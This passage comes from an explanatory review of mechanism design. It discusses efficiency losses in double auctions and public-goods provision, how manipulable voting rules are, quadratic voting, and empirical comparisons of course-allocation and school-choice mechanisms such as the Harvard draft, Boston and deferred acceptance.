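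The rule doesn't always cancel a trade. If the fourth buyer's value were $16, the midpoint would be $48, and all three pairs would trade at that price. When the rule does cancel a trade, it cancels the least valuable of the k worthwhile ones, so it loses at most 1/k of the total gain. With one buyer and one seller, canceling the only trade loses the whole gain.

The auctioneer's share can be large. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, give an example of this kind: nine buyers value a good at $100 and a tenth at $99, while nine sellers value it at $0 and a tenth at $1. McAfee's rule carries out nine trades worth $900 in total, but buyers pay $99 and sellers receive $1, so the auctioneer keeps $882. Their mechanism uses a single price for both sides. When it has to drop a trade, it excludes the buyer with the lowest value among those who should trade, and a seller chosen by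 lottery. It is still strategyproof, the traders keep all the money, and the expected loss is at most 1/k. However, the lottery can exclude a seller who would have gained a lot. In the bicycle example, the average gain would be about $103, compared with $120 under McAfee's rule.

An ordinary market with many traders can be nearly efficient without a strategyproof rule. In a double auction, buyers and sellers name prices, and the auctioneer sets a price that balances supply and demand. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) studied such auctions with m buyers and m sellers whose values are private and independent. They proved that in any equilibrium, traders misstate their values by an amount of order 1/m, and the market loses a share of the possible gains from trade of order 1/m².

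The fraction of gains lost shrinks faster than the lies because the lies prevent only the least valuable trades. If everyone misstates their value by about 1/m, only people whose values are within about 1/m of the price miss out. On average there are only a few of them, however large the market is, and each lost trade is worth about 1/m. The total loss is therefore of order 1/m, while the total gain grows in proportion to m, so the fraction lost is of order 1/m².

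Rustichini (1992), the discussion paper that preceded the article, gives a loss of order 1/m for a mechanism with separate prices for buyers and sellers, and of order 1/√m for a fixed price. McAfee's rule fits the 1/m rate if the auctioneer's share counts as lost, because its two prices differ by about 1/m on each of about m trades.

*The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) gives the losses for small markets in which every value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The second column shows how far the value of the last buyer to trade must exceed that of the last seller under the second-best mechanism.

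| Traders on each side | Required difference | Loss, second-best mechanism | Loss, fixed price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 12.6% |

With six traders on each side, the second-best mechanism achieves 99.31% of the possible gain. The fixed-price mechanism improves slowly because the number of willing buyers rarely equals the number of willing sellers. When the numbers differ, it excludes traders at random, including some who would have gained a lot.

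Unlike the second-best mechanism, a double auction does not depend on the distribution of values. Satterthwaite and Williams proved in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* that no mechanism meeting the incentive, participation and budget constraints has a worst-case loss that shrinks faster than the double auction's. In their calculations for two, four and eight traders on each side, the double auction's loss was at most slightly larger than the second-best mechanism's.

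Adding traders reduces the conflict only if they can compete with one another. If a hundred buyers can each trade with only one seller, and no two share a seller, the market is a hundred separate pairs and its size doesn't help. This is why the second-best mechanism guarantees only half of the first-best gain in matching markets of any size, as Bei and colleagues proved. Liu and colleagues showed that competition between trades never lowers this guarantee.

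Replicating the participants in a partnership can remove the loss entirely. Under Cramton and colleagues' condition for uniform values, a sole owner and one buyer can't trade efficiently. If two people each own half of the piano and two others own nothing, they can, because 2 × (1/2)^(4/3) is about 0.794, just below the limit of 4/5. Unlike the sellers in a market, these owners may end up buying.

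### Shared goods that people can refuse to pay for

Suppose a park would cost a group $50 per person. Each person values it at $20 or $100 with equal probability, and only they know which. The average value is $60, so in a large group the park is almost certainly worth building. Nobody has to pay more than the park is worth to them, so the people who value it at $20 won't pay $50.

The others must therefore pay more, but they can pretend to value the park at $20. The group builds the park with probability H if a given person reports $100 and with probability L if they report $20. A person who values the park at $100 can gain 80L dollars by reporting $20, so the mechanism can charge them at most 100H − 80L dollars on average. In a large group, one report hardly changes the decision, so H and L are almost equal, and everyone pays about $20 for a park that costs $50 each.

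To cover the cost, the group must build only when unusually many people report $100, because only then is a single report likely to be decisive. The table shows the greatest chance of building that any Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can achieve without a subsidy.

| People | Chance that the park is worth its cost | Greatest possible chance of building it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
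| 10 | 83% | 27% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.02% |

With 100 people, at least 68 of them must value the park at $100, although 38 would be enough to justify it.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that, under very mild conditions, if everyone must agree to a project and their values are independent, the chance that the group carries out a worthwhile project goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which the same happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

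The theorem concerns projects whose cost grows in proportion to the group. According to *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021), Martin Hellwig showed in 2003 that if the cost stays fixed, the second-best mechanism approaches full efficiency as the group grows. Xi and Xie found that the boundary between these cases is a cost that grows like √n, where n is the number of people, because the revenue a group can raise grows at that rate. For example, if people value a project at anywhere between $0 and $100 with equal likelihood, a large group can raise at most about 23√n dollars on average. A million people could raise about $23,000 for a project worth $50 million to them.

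If the cost grows more slowly than √n, Xi and Xie's strategyproof rule raises enough money and approaches full efficiency. The group builds unless the sum of the reports falls more than a set allowance below its expected value. Each person pays the lowest value they could have reported without changing the decision, given the others' reports. This allowance must grow slightly faster than √n. If it grew much faster, the group would almost always build, so nobody's report would matter and nobody would pay. If it grew more slowly, the group would too often fail to build. The designer needs to know only the average value, not the whole distribution.

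A designer who doesn't rely on a prior faces a similar problem. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considers a firm that first maximises its profit in the worst case, then in the next worst, and so on. If such a firm auctions a private good, the good always goes to whoever values it most. If it sells a public good to a large group at a constant cost per person, and people's values are either high or low, it will probably not provide the good unless nearly everyone's value is high.

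These results depend on participants' right to refuse. If the decision costs nothing to carry out and everyone must take part, the conflict shrinks as the number of participants grows. Xi and Xie note that the money VCG collects then shrinks to zero on average, since hardly anyone changes the result.

### How often a lie pays in an election

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by lying for some set of ballots. Such sets do not become exponentially rarer as the electorate grows. If they did, a few hundred voters would be enough to make the problem disappear. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers rules with three options that differ substantially from a dictatorship and from any rule with only two possible winners. It proves that if voters' rankings are random,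 a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended this to more options for rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. They showed that the share of ballot sets in which a voter can gain by lying falls no faster than an inverse polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. Under plurality voting with n voters and random ballots, for example, the share falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in voters reduces it only about tenfold.

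The proven bounds are too small to be informative about real elections. Isaksson and colleagues give a lower limit on the chance that randomly changing one voter's ballot gets that voter an outcome they prefer. With n voters and m options, the limit has n⁴m³⁴ in its denominator. For 100 voters and four options, it is below 10⁻³⁷. The theorems also assume that all rankings are equally likely, which isn't true of real electorates.

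### How much a lie is worth

A voter may gain too little from lying for it to be worth the trouble. The economist Gabriel Carroll proposed measuring a voting rule's manipulability for a voter who believes the others' ballots are drawn independently from the same distribution, again with utilities between 0 and 1.

Suppose 101 people each vote for one building, and the building with the most votes wins. Ann values the park at 1, the library at almost 1 and the pool at 0, and she thinks each of the other 100 people is equally likely to vote for the library or the pool. There is an 8% chance that those votes tie. If they do, a vote for the park leaves the result to chance, while a vote for the library makes the library win. Lying by voting for the library therefore raises Ann's expected utility by about 0.04. This gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows.

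Azevedo and Budish use a looser standard, which they call strategyproofness in the large. A mechanism meets it if the expected gain from lying shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows, whenever the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance. An auction of many identical items passes if all winners pay the same price, because one bidder among thousands hardly affects that price. It fails if winners pay their own bids, because someone who values an item highly does better to bid just above the expected cut-off, however many others take part. The Boston school mechanism also fails, because ranking an oversubscribed school first remains risky no matter how many families take part.

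This standard is less useful for comparing voting rules. Nearly all of them meet it, because one ballot seldom decides a large election under any of the usual rules.

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would always be at least as good for that voter as the best lie. This measure doesn't depend on utilities or beliefs. Suppose the other 100 votes in Ann's case split evenly. Her lie elects the library for certain, and to do at least as well honestly, she would need 50 more people to vote for the park with her. The table shows both measures for her situation.

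| Voters | Expected gain from Ann's lie | Extra honest votes it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 10,001 | 0.004 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0004 | 500,000 |

The measures move in opposite directions because a lie rarely changes the outcome in a large electorate, but when it does, it can be worth as much as half of the other votes.

Some voting rules limit this advantage. Under the Borda count with m options, a ballot gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0. If Ann prefers the library to the pool, her honest ballot gives the library at least one more point than the pool, and no lie can raise that difference above m − 1. Each extra honest ballot adds at least one point to the difference, so m − 2 of them are enough to match any lie, however many people vote. Under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular option round by round,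 the number needed is n − 1. Berker and colleagues proved that no rule that treats voters alike and lets every option win can guarantee that fewer than m − 2 extra ballots are enough for electorates of every size.

A small gain for each voter doesn't imply a small effect on the outcome. If many people whose favourites seem hopeless vote for their second choice instead, they can change the winner in an electorate of any size.

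In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato show how to turn any deterministic voting rule into a slightly random one that almost always gives the same result in a large enough electorate and under which every voter does best to be honest. A little randomness can be enough because, if nobody expects a near tie, the probability that one ballot decides the election falls exponentially with the number of voters, n. If the rule replaces the vote with a strategyproof lottery with some small fixed probability, each ballot's influence on that lottery falls only like 1/n. In a large electorate, the incentive to be honest in the lottery therefore outweighs the incentive to lie in the vote.

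### Many decisions instead of many people

Without payments, a rule for a single decision can't be both Bayesian incentive compatible and ex ante Pareto-efficient unless it is a dictatorship. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that the welfare loss becomes negligible if the same people make many similar decisions. Their mechanism limits how often each person may give each report, so nobody can claim to feel strongly every time.

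Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about two separate matters. On each matter, a person gains 1 or 5 from getting their way, with equal probability. If they decide each matter on its own, both will always claim to gain 5, so they can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an average total of 3 per matter. Always favouring the person who cares more would give 4.

Now suppose Ann and Ben must each mark one matter as important. If they mark different matters, each gets their way on the one they marked. If they mark the same one, they toss a coin for each matter. Ann does best to mark the matter she cares about more, whatever Ben marks. For example, if she would gain 5 from getting her way on the first matter and 1 on the second, she does best to mark the first.

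- If Ben marks the first, marking it too gives her 3 on average, while marking the second gives her 1.
- If Ben marks the second, marking the first gives her 5, while marking the second gives her 3.

The average total is now 3.5 per matter, so linking just two decisions removes half of the loss.

With 100 matters, each person would have to label exactly 50 as important. The number truly important to a person is usually close to 50, so each person would have to mislabel only about four on average. With K matters, the mislabeled share falls like 1/√K, so total welfare approaches 4 per matter. The same method works for a buyer and a seller who trade many objects, since the seller can't claim a high value for every one.

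The designer must know how often strong preferences occur, and the decisions must be independent of one another. The quota also treats everyone as if they cared equally overall. If Ann feels strongly about 80 of the 100 matters and Ben about 20, each still gets 50 "important" marks, and total welfare is lower than it could be.

### Buying votes at a rising price

Quadratic voting uses money and a large group to measure how strongly people prefer an option. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analysed it for a choice between two options. People buy as many votes as they like and pay the square of that number in dollars, so one vote costs $1 and ten cost $100. The option with more votes wins.

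Suppose everyone thinks that each extra vote they buy raises their side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Someone with $100 at stake then gains $2 from an extra vote. The cost of an extra vote rises by about $2 for every vote already bought, so they stop at one. Someone with $1,000 at stake stops at ten. People therefore buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. If 51 people would each gain $100 from a park and 49 would each gain $1,000 from a library, the library wins by 490 votes to 51, whereas the park would win an ordinary majority vote. If every vote had the same price, the people with the most at stake would keep buying and everyone else would buy none.

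Quadratic voting is not strategyproof, because the best number of votes to buy depends on how close a person expects the result to be. Lalley and Weyl studied its equilibria in large groups, assuming that people's values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution, with a smooth density and a limited range. They found that quadratic voting approaches full efficiency as the group grows. As with other mechanisms that use money, the rich may buy more votes simply because a dollar means less to them.

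Collusion is a particular problem because the price per vote rises with the number of votes one person buys. One person pays $100 for ten votes, but ten people who buy one vote each pay $10 in total. Anyone who can recruit friends or register under several names can therefore buy influence much more cheaply than the rule is meant to allow.

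## How much welfare do strategyproof and manipulable mechanisms yield in practice?

To compare mechanisms in use, researchers need to know participants' true preferences, but a manipulable mechanism records only what they reported. Some researchers survey participants about their true preferences. Others infer these from the reports, using a model of how people decide what to report.

### Choosing courses at Harvard Business School

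In 2005 Harvard Business School allocated ten elective courses each to about 900 students. Students ranked the courses, and a computer used the rankings to pick one course per student in each round. It drew the order of students at random for the first round and reversed it after each round. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied how students used this draft and how much welfare they lost as a result.

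Suppose Ann's favourite course never fills up, while her second favourite fills up in the first round. If she ranks them honestly, she uses her first pick on her favourite and misses the other, but if she swaps them, she gets both. According to an earlier abstract of Budish and Cantillon's *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, this incentive to overrate popular courses does not vanish as the number of students grows.

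In May the school had polled students on their five favourite courses, and the answers didn't affect who got which course. Budish and Cantillon treated these answers as honest and compared them with the rankings students submitted in July. Demand differed significantly for 49% of the 83 courses, and the most oversubscribed ones tended to rank higher in July. A poll the following January, when students again had nothing to gain by lying, differed from the May poll for only 16% of courses. This suggests that students ranked courses tactically in July, although only 163 students answered in January, so the test could have missed some changes in taste.

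Budish and Cantillon then simulated the draft with the 456 students who had answered the May poll, once using their honest rankings and once using their July rankings. They also simulated the strategyproof alternative, random serial dictatorship, which is random priority for people who want several items. Students choose in random order, and each takes all ten courses at once.

| | Draft, honest rankings | Draft, actual rankings | Random serial dictatorship |
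|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| Average rank of a student's ten courses (best possible 5.5) | 7.76 | 8.35 | 8.94 |

Manipulation lowered welfare because students took places in the most popular courses even when they preferred others, and some students missed out on courses they had ranked too low. On average, the researchers found swaps that would have benefited 84% of students without hurting anyone. But the school could not make students rank honestly in the draft, so its choice was between the last two columns, and the manipulable rule did better.

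### Why taking turns matters

Random serial dictatorship is Pareto-efficient after the draw, but it lets lucky students take their tenth choice before unlucky ones get their first. Budish and Cantillon call this "callousness".

- **Dictatorship.** The first student takes their two favourites. The second student's favourite is still available half the time.
- **Draft.** The first student takes one course, the second takes two, and the first takes the last one. The second student now gets their favourite three quarters of the time. The first student always does.

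The average rank improves from 2 to about 1.94 because the first student loses less than the second gains. With many students, ten courses each and random rankings, the share of students who get their favourite course approaches 95% under a draft in which students pick honestly and 50% under the dictatorship. If each person wants only one item, the draft and the dictatorship are identical.

In the Harvard simulations, 29% of students got all ten of their favourite courses under the dictatorship, compared with about 1% in the draft. But more than 17% got courses with an average rank worse than 12, also compared with about 1% in the draft. The data don't record strength of preference, so the welfare comparison depends on how students' utility is assumed to relate to their rankings. Budish and Cantillon tried two opposite assumptions, that only the average rank matters and that getting the favourite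 course matters above all. Between 75% and 81% of students preferred the draft under these assumptions, even when they were treated as risk-neutral.

The dictatorship is hard to improve on with another strategyproof rule, because theorists had already shown that when people want several items, essentially only dictatorships are both strategyproof and efficient after the draw. Budish therefore designed a rule that is strategyproof only in large groups and gives students roughly equal chances to choose. It did better than both the draft and the dictatorship on the Harvard data. In *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*, Budish and Kessler (2015) tested whether students could describe their preferences in the detail the rule requires. Their laboratory experiment used Wharton business students' real course preferences and led Wharton to change its allocation mechanism.

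### How a manipulable rule can help families

Like the Boston mechanism, deferred acceptance begins with first choices, but each school accepts children only provisionally, up to its capacity, in order of priority. The children it rejects apply to their next choice, which compares them with the children it is already holding and may reject some of those instead. The process ends when there are no more rejections. Ranking a popular school first therefore doesn't hurt a child's chances at other schools, so it is best to rank schools honestly. But if the city limits the length of the list, a child who ranks honestly may use up a place on a school they have no chance of getting into.

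In 2011 Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda argued that the Boston mechanism can nevertheless yield higher welfare, because it makes families weigh how much they want a school against the risk of missing it. The earlier housing example illustrates this if the houses are schools with one place each. Everyone likes A best, but B is worth 0.9 to Ann and only 0.1 to Ben and Cat. With no priorities, deferred acceptance gives each student an equal chance at each school, as random priority did, and the expected total is about 1.37. Under the Boston mechanism, Ann does best to rank B first and get it for certain, while Ben and Cat compete for A, and the expected total rises to 1.9.

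The gain disappears if families misjudge their chances. Suppose Ann ranks A first because she thinks B will still be available as her second choice, while Ben ranks B first because he thinks he has no chance at A. Ben gets B, and Ann and Cat compete for A. The expected total falls to 1.1, less than under deferred acceptance.

### Estimates from three cities

Estimating which effect is larger requires a common unit of welfare, and researchers often use distance. If a family is willing to travel an extra mile to a better school, that school is worth at least the extra mile to them. Under a manipulable rule, a family's list may not match its true preferences, so Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, treated each list as a choice of lottery. Every possible list gives a family a particular set of admission chances, and the list it submits shows which lottery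 it preferred.

One study used about 2,100 applications to kindergartens in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2004 to 2008. The city used a version of the Boston mechanism and gave children priority at the two schools nearest their home. Families living just outside a school's priority area were about 6 percentage points less likely to rank it first than families just inside, which suggests that many ranked schools tactically. An estimated 83% of children got the school they ranked first, but only 72% got their true favourite.

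If families judged their chances correctly, the average child was better off under the Cambridge rule than under deferred acceptance, by the equivalent of a trip to school 0.08 miles shorter. This small gain leaves out the time families spent deciding how to fill in the form.

Agarwal and Somaini estimated that about a third of Cambridge families reported honestly regardless of their chances. On average, these families did slightly better under the Boston mechanism than they would have under deferred acceptance, although the Boston mechanism is often criticised for harming honest families. They got their favourite school slightly more often than strategic families did, because some strategic families avoided popular schools, but they got their second choice only about half as often (6.5% compared with 12.3%). Among families whose income was too high for subsidised school lunches, 17% of honest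 families were left without a place, compared with 6% of strategic ones.

Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, studied Barcelona, where families with children turning three chose among more than 300 schools. They estimated preferences from 2006 applications and tested their model on 2007, when the city suddenly redrew the zones that gave families priority. The share of families whose first choice was a school in their old zone but outside their new one fell from 24% in 2006 to 12% in 2007. The model predicted about 15% for 2007.

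Welfare was measured in euros, using the fees that some schools charge. Switching to deferred acceptance would have cost the average family the equivalent of €1,020, with 33% of families losing and 12% gaining. Families who reported honestly, about 4% of the total, would have lost more, about €1,970. The families who gained tended to live in zones with better schools.

Another strategyproof rule, top trading cycles, would have done better than the Boston mechanism by €460 on average. It lets children trade priorities, so if Ann has priority at Ben's favourite school and Ben has priority at hers, they swap. Under deferred acceptance, these priorities keep more children in their own zones. Of the families whose favourite school was outside their zone, 59% would have got it under top trading cycles, compared with 47% under the Boston mechanism and 42% under deferred acceptance. Strategyproofness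 alone therefore did not require the loss in Barcelona, which came from how deferred acceptance treats priorities.

Both studies relied on assumptions about what families believed. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) instead surveyed families about their beliefs. They interviewed 417 households in New Haven, Connecticut, with children about to enter high school in 2015 and 2017, when the city used the Boston mechanism or a close variant. Families' estimates of their admission chances were off by 37 percentage points on average. They also underestimated how much ranking a school lower reduced their chances, so some probably missed schools they could have got into. About a third of respondents did not list their favourite school first.

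With these beliefs in the model, switching to deferred acceptance with honest reports would have raised average welfare by the equivalent of 3.9 fewer miles of travel per trip. If the model instead assumed that families judged their chances correctly, the same switch appeared to lower average welfare by the equivalent of 1.8 miles.

| City | Assumption about families | Effect of deferred acceptance on average welfare |
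|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | They know their chances | −0.08 miles |
| Cambridge | They have partly mistaken beliefs | about −0.03 miles |
| Cambridge | They all report honestly under either rule | +0.07 miles |
| Barcelona | Strategic families know their chances | −€1,020 |
| New Haven | They know their chances | −1.8 miles |
| New Haven | They have the beliefs found in the survey | +3.9 miles |

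If every New Haven family had known its chances of admission, the existing rule would have done about half a mile better than deferred acceptance. But families who used the district's information were no better at judging them than families who didn't, so better leaflets alone might not have achieved this.

The New Haven result may not hold in other cities. Families may know their chances better in Cambridge, where a few schools were popular every year, or in Barcelona, where the rule had been in place for a long time, but nobody surveyed their beliefs in the same way. The estimated losses also depend on the unit of measurement. In Barcelona, the least educated families would have lost the most from deferred acceptance in the model's units of utility, but families with a high-school education would have lost the most in euros. The least educated families were more sensitive to fees, so the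 same loss of utility was worth fewer euros to them.

### Do people report honestly when honesty is best?

These comparisons usually assume that everyone reports honestly under a strategyproof rule, but many people don't. In an experiment from *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), participants received an assigned ranking of schools. Of the 168 people who used deferred acceptance without a chance to appeal, only 29% submitted that ranking in full. This measure is strict because it counts any change to the list as a misreport, and some changes have no effect on the result.

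People also make mistakes when they know the mechanism well. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek ran an experiment with 1,714 American medical students who had just taken part in the national match for hospital training posts, which uses a form of deferred acceptance. In a similar task for money, 23% of the students misreported their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied a match for graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where applicants could rank the same place with and without a scholarship. About 19% ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one off their list.

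Such mistakes need not do much harm. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He found that most of the mistakes they could identify in Australian university admissions did not affect where applicants ended up, often because the applicant had no realistic chance of the place they left out. In New Haven, the estimated advantage of deferred acceptance also persisted under a wide range of assumptions about misreporting.

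Beliefs about admission chances can matter even if all applicants are honest, because families must first decide how many schools to look into. A family that is too optimistic about its chances at a favourite school may stop looking too early. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues found in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that live feedback on admission chances helped applicants search more effectively.

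Auction experiments offer a clue to why people lie when it can't help them. In the 1980s, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people kept bidding more than their value in sealed second-price auctions. People soon learned to bid honestly in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, even though staying in until the price reaches one's value is equivalent to submitting that value as a sealed bid.

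In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed an explanation. He called a mechanism obviously strategyproof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from honesty, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying honest. Suppose a piano is worth $90 to Ann. In a sealed second-price auction, an honest bid may win her nothing, while a bid of $100 may win her the piano for $10. To see that overbidding is a mistake, she must compare the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids. In an ascending auction that has reached $80, leaving gives her nothing, and staying until $90 can't leave her worse off. Above $90, staying can't benefit her and may lose her money.

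Li tested this with groups of four who chose among cash prizes in a random order. When they submitted rankings in advance, 36% of the games ended with a different allocation than honest play would have produced. When they picked in turn, which is obviously strategyproof, only 7% did. But Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategyproof version in general.

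Honesty depends on more than incentives. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported their preferences honestly more often under a manipulable variant of deferred acceptance, designed to be more efficient, than under deferred acceptance itself.

Explaining the rule better has had modest results so far. In 2024 Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz, Guy Ishai and Clayton Thomas taught laboratory participants how deferred acceptance works, and many learned to calculate its results correctly without realising that honesty was best. More people understood why honesty was best when they were told that the other applicants' reports determine which schools are open to them, and that they then get the one they ranked highest. On average this changed their behaviour little, but those who understood it well reported honestly at very high rates.
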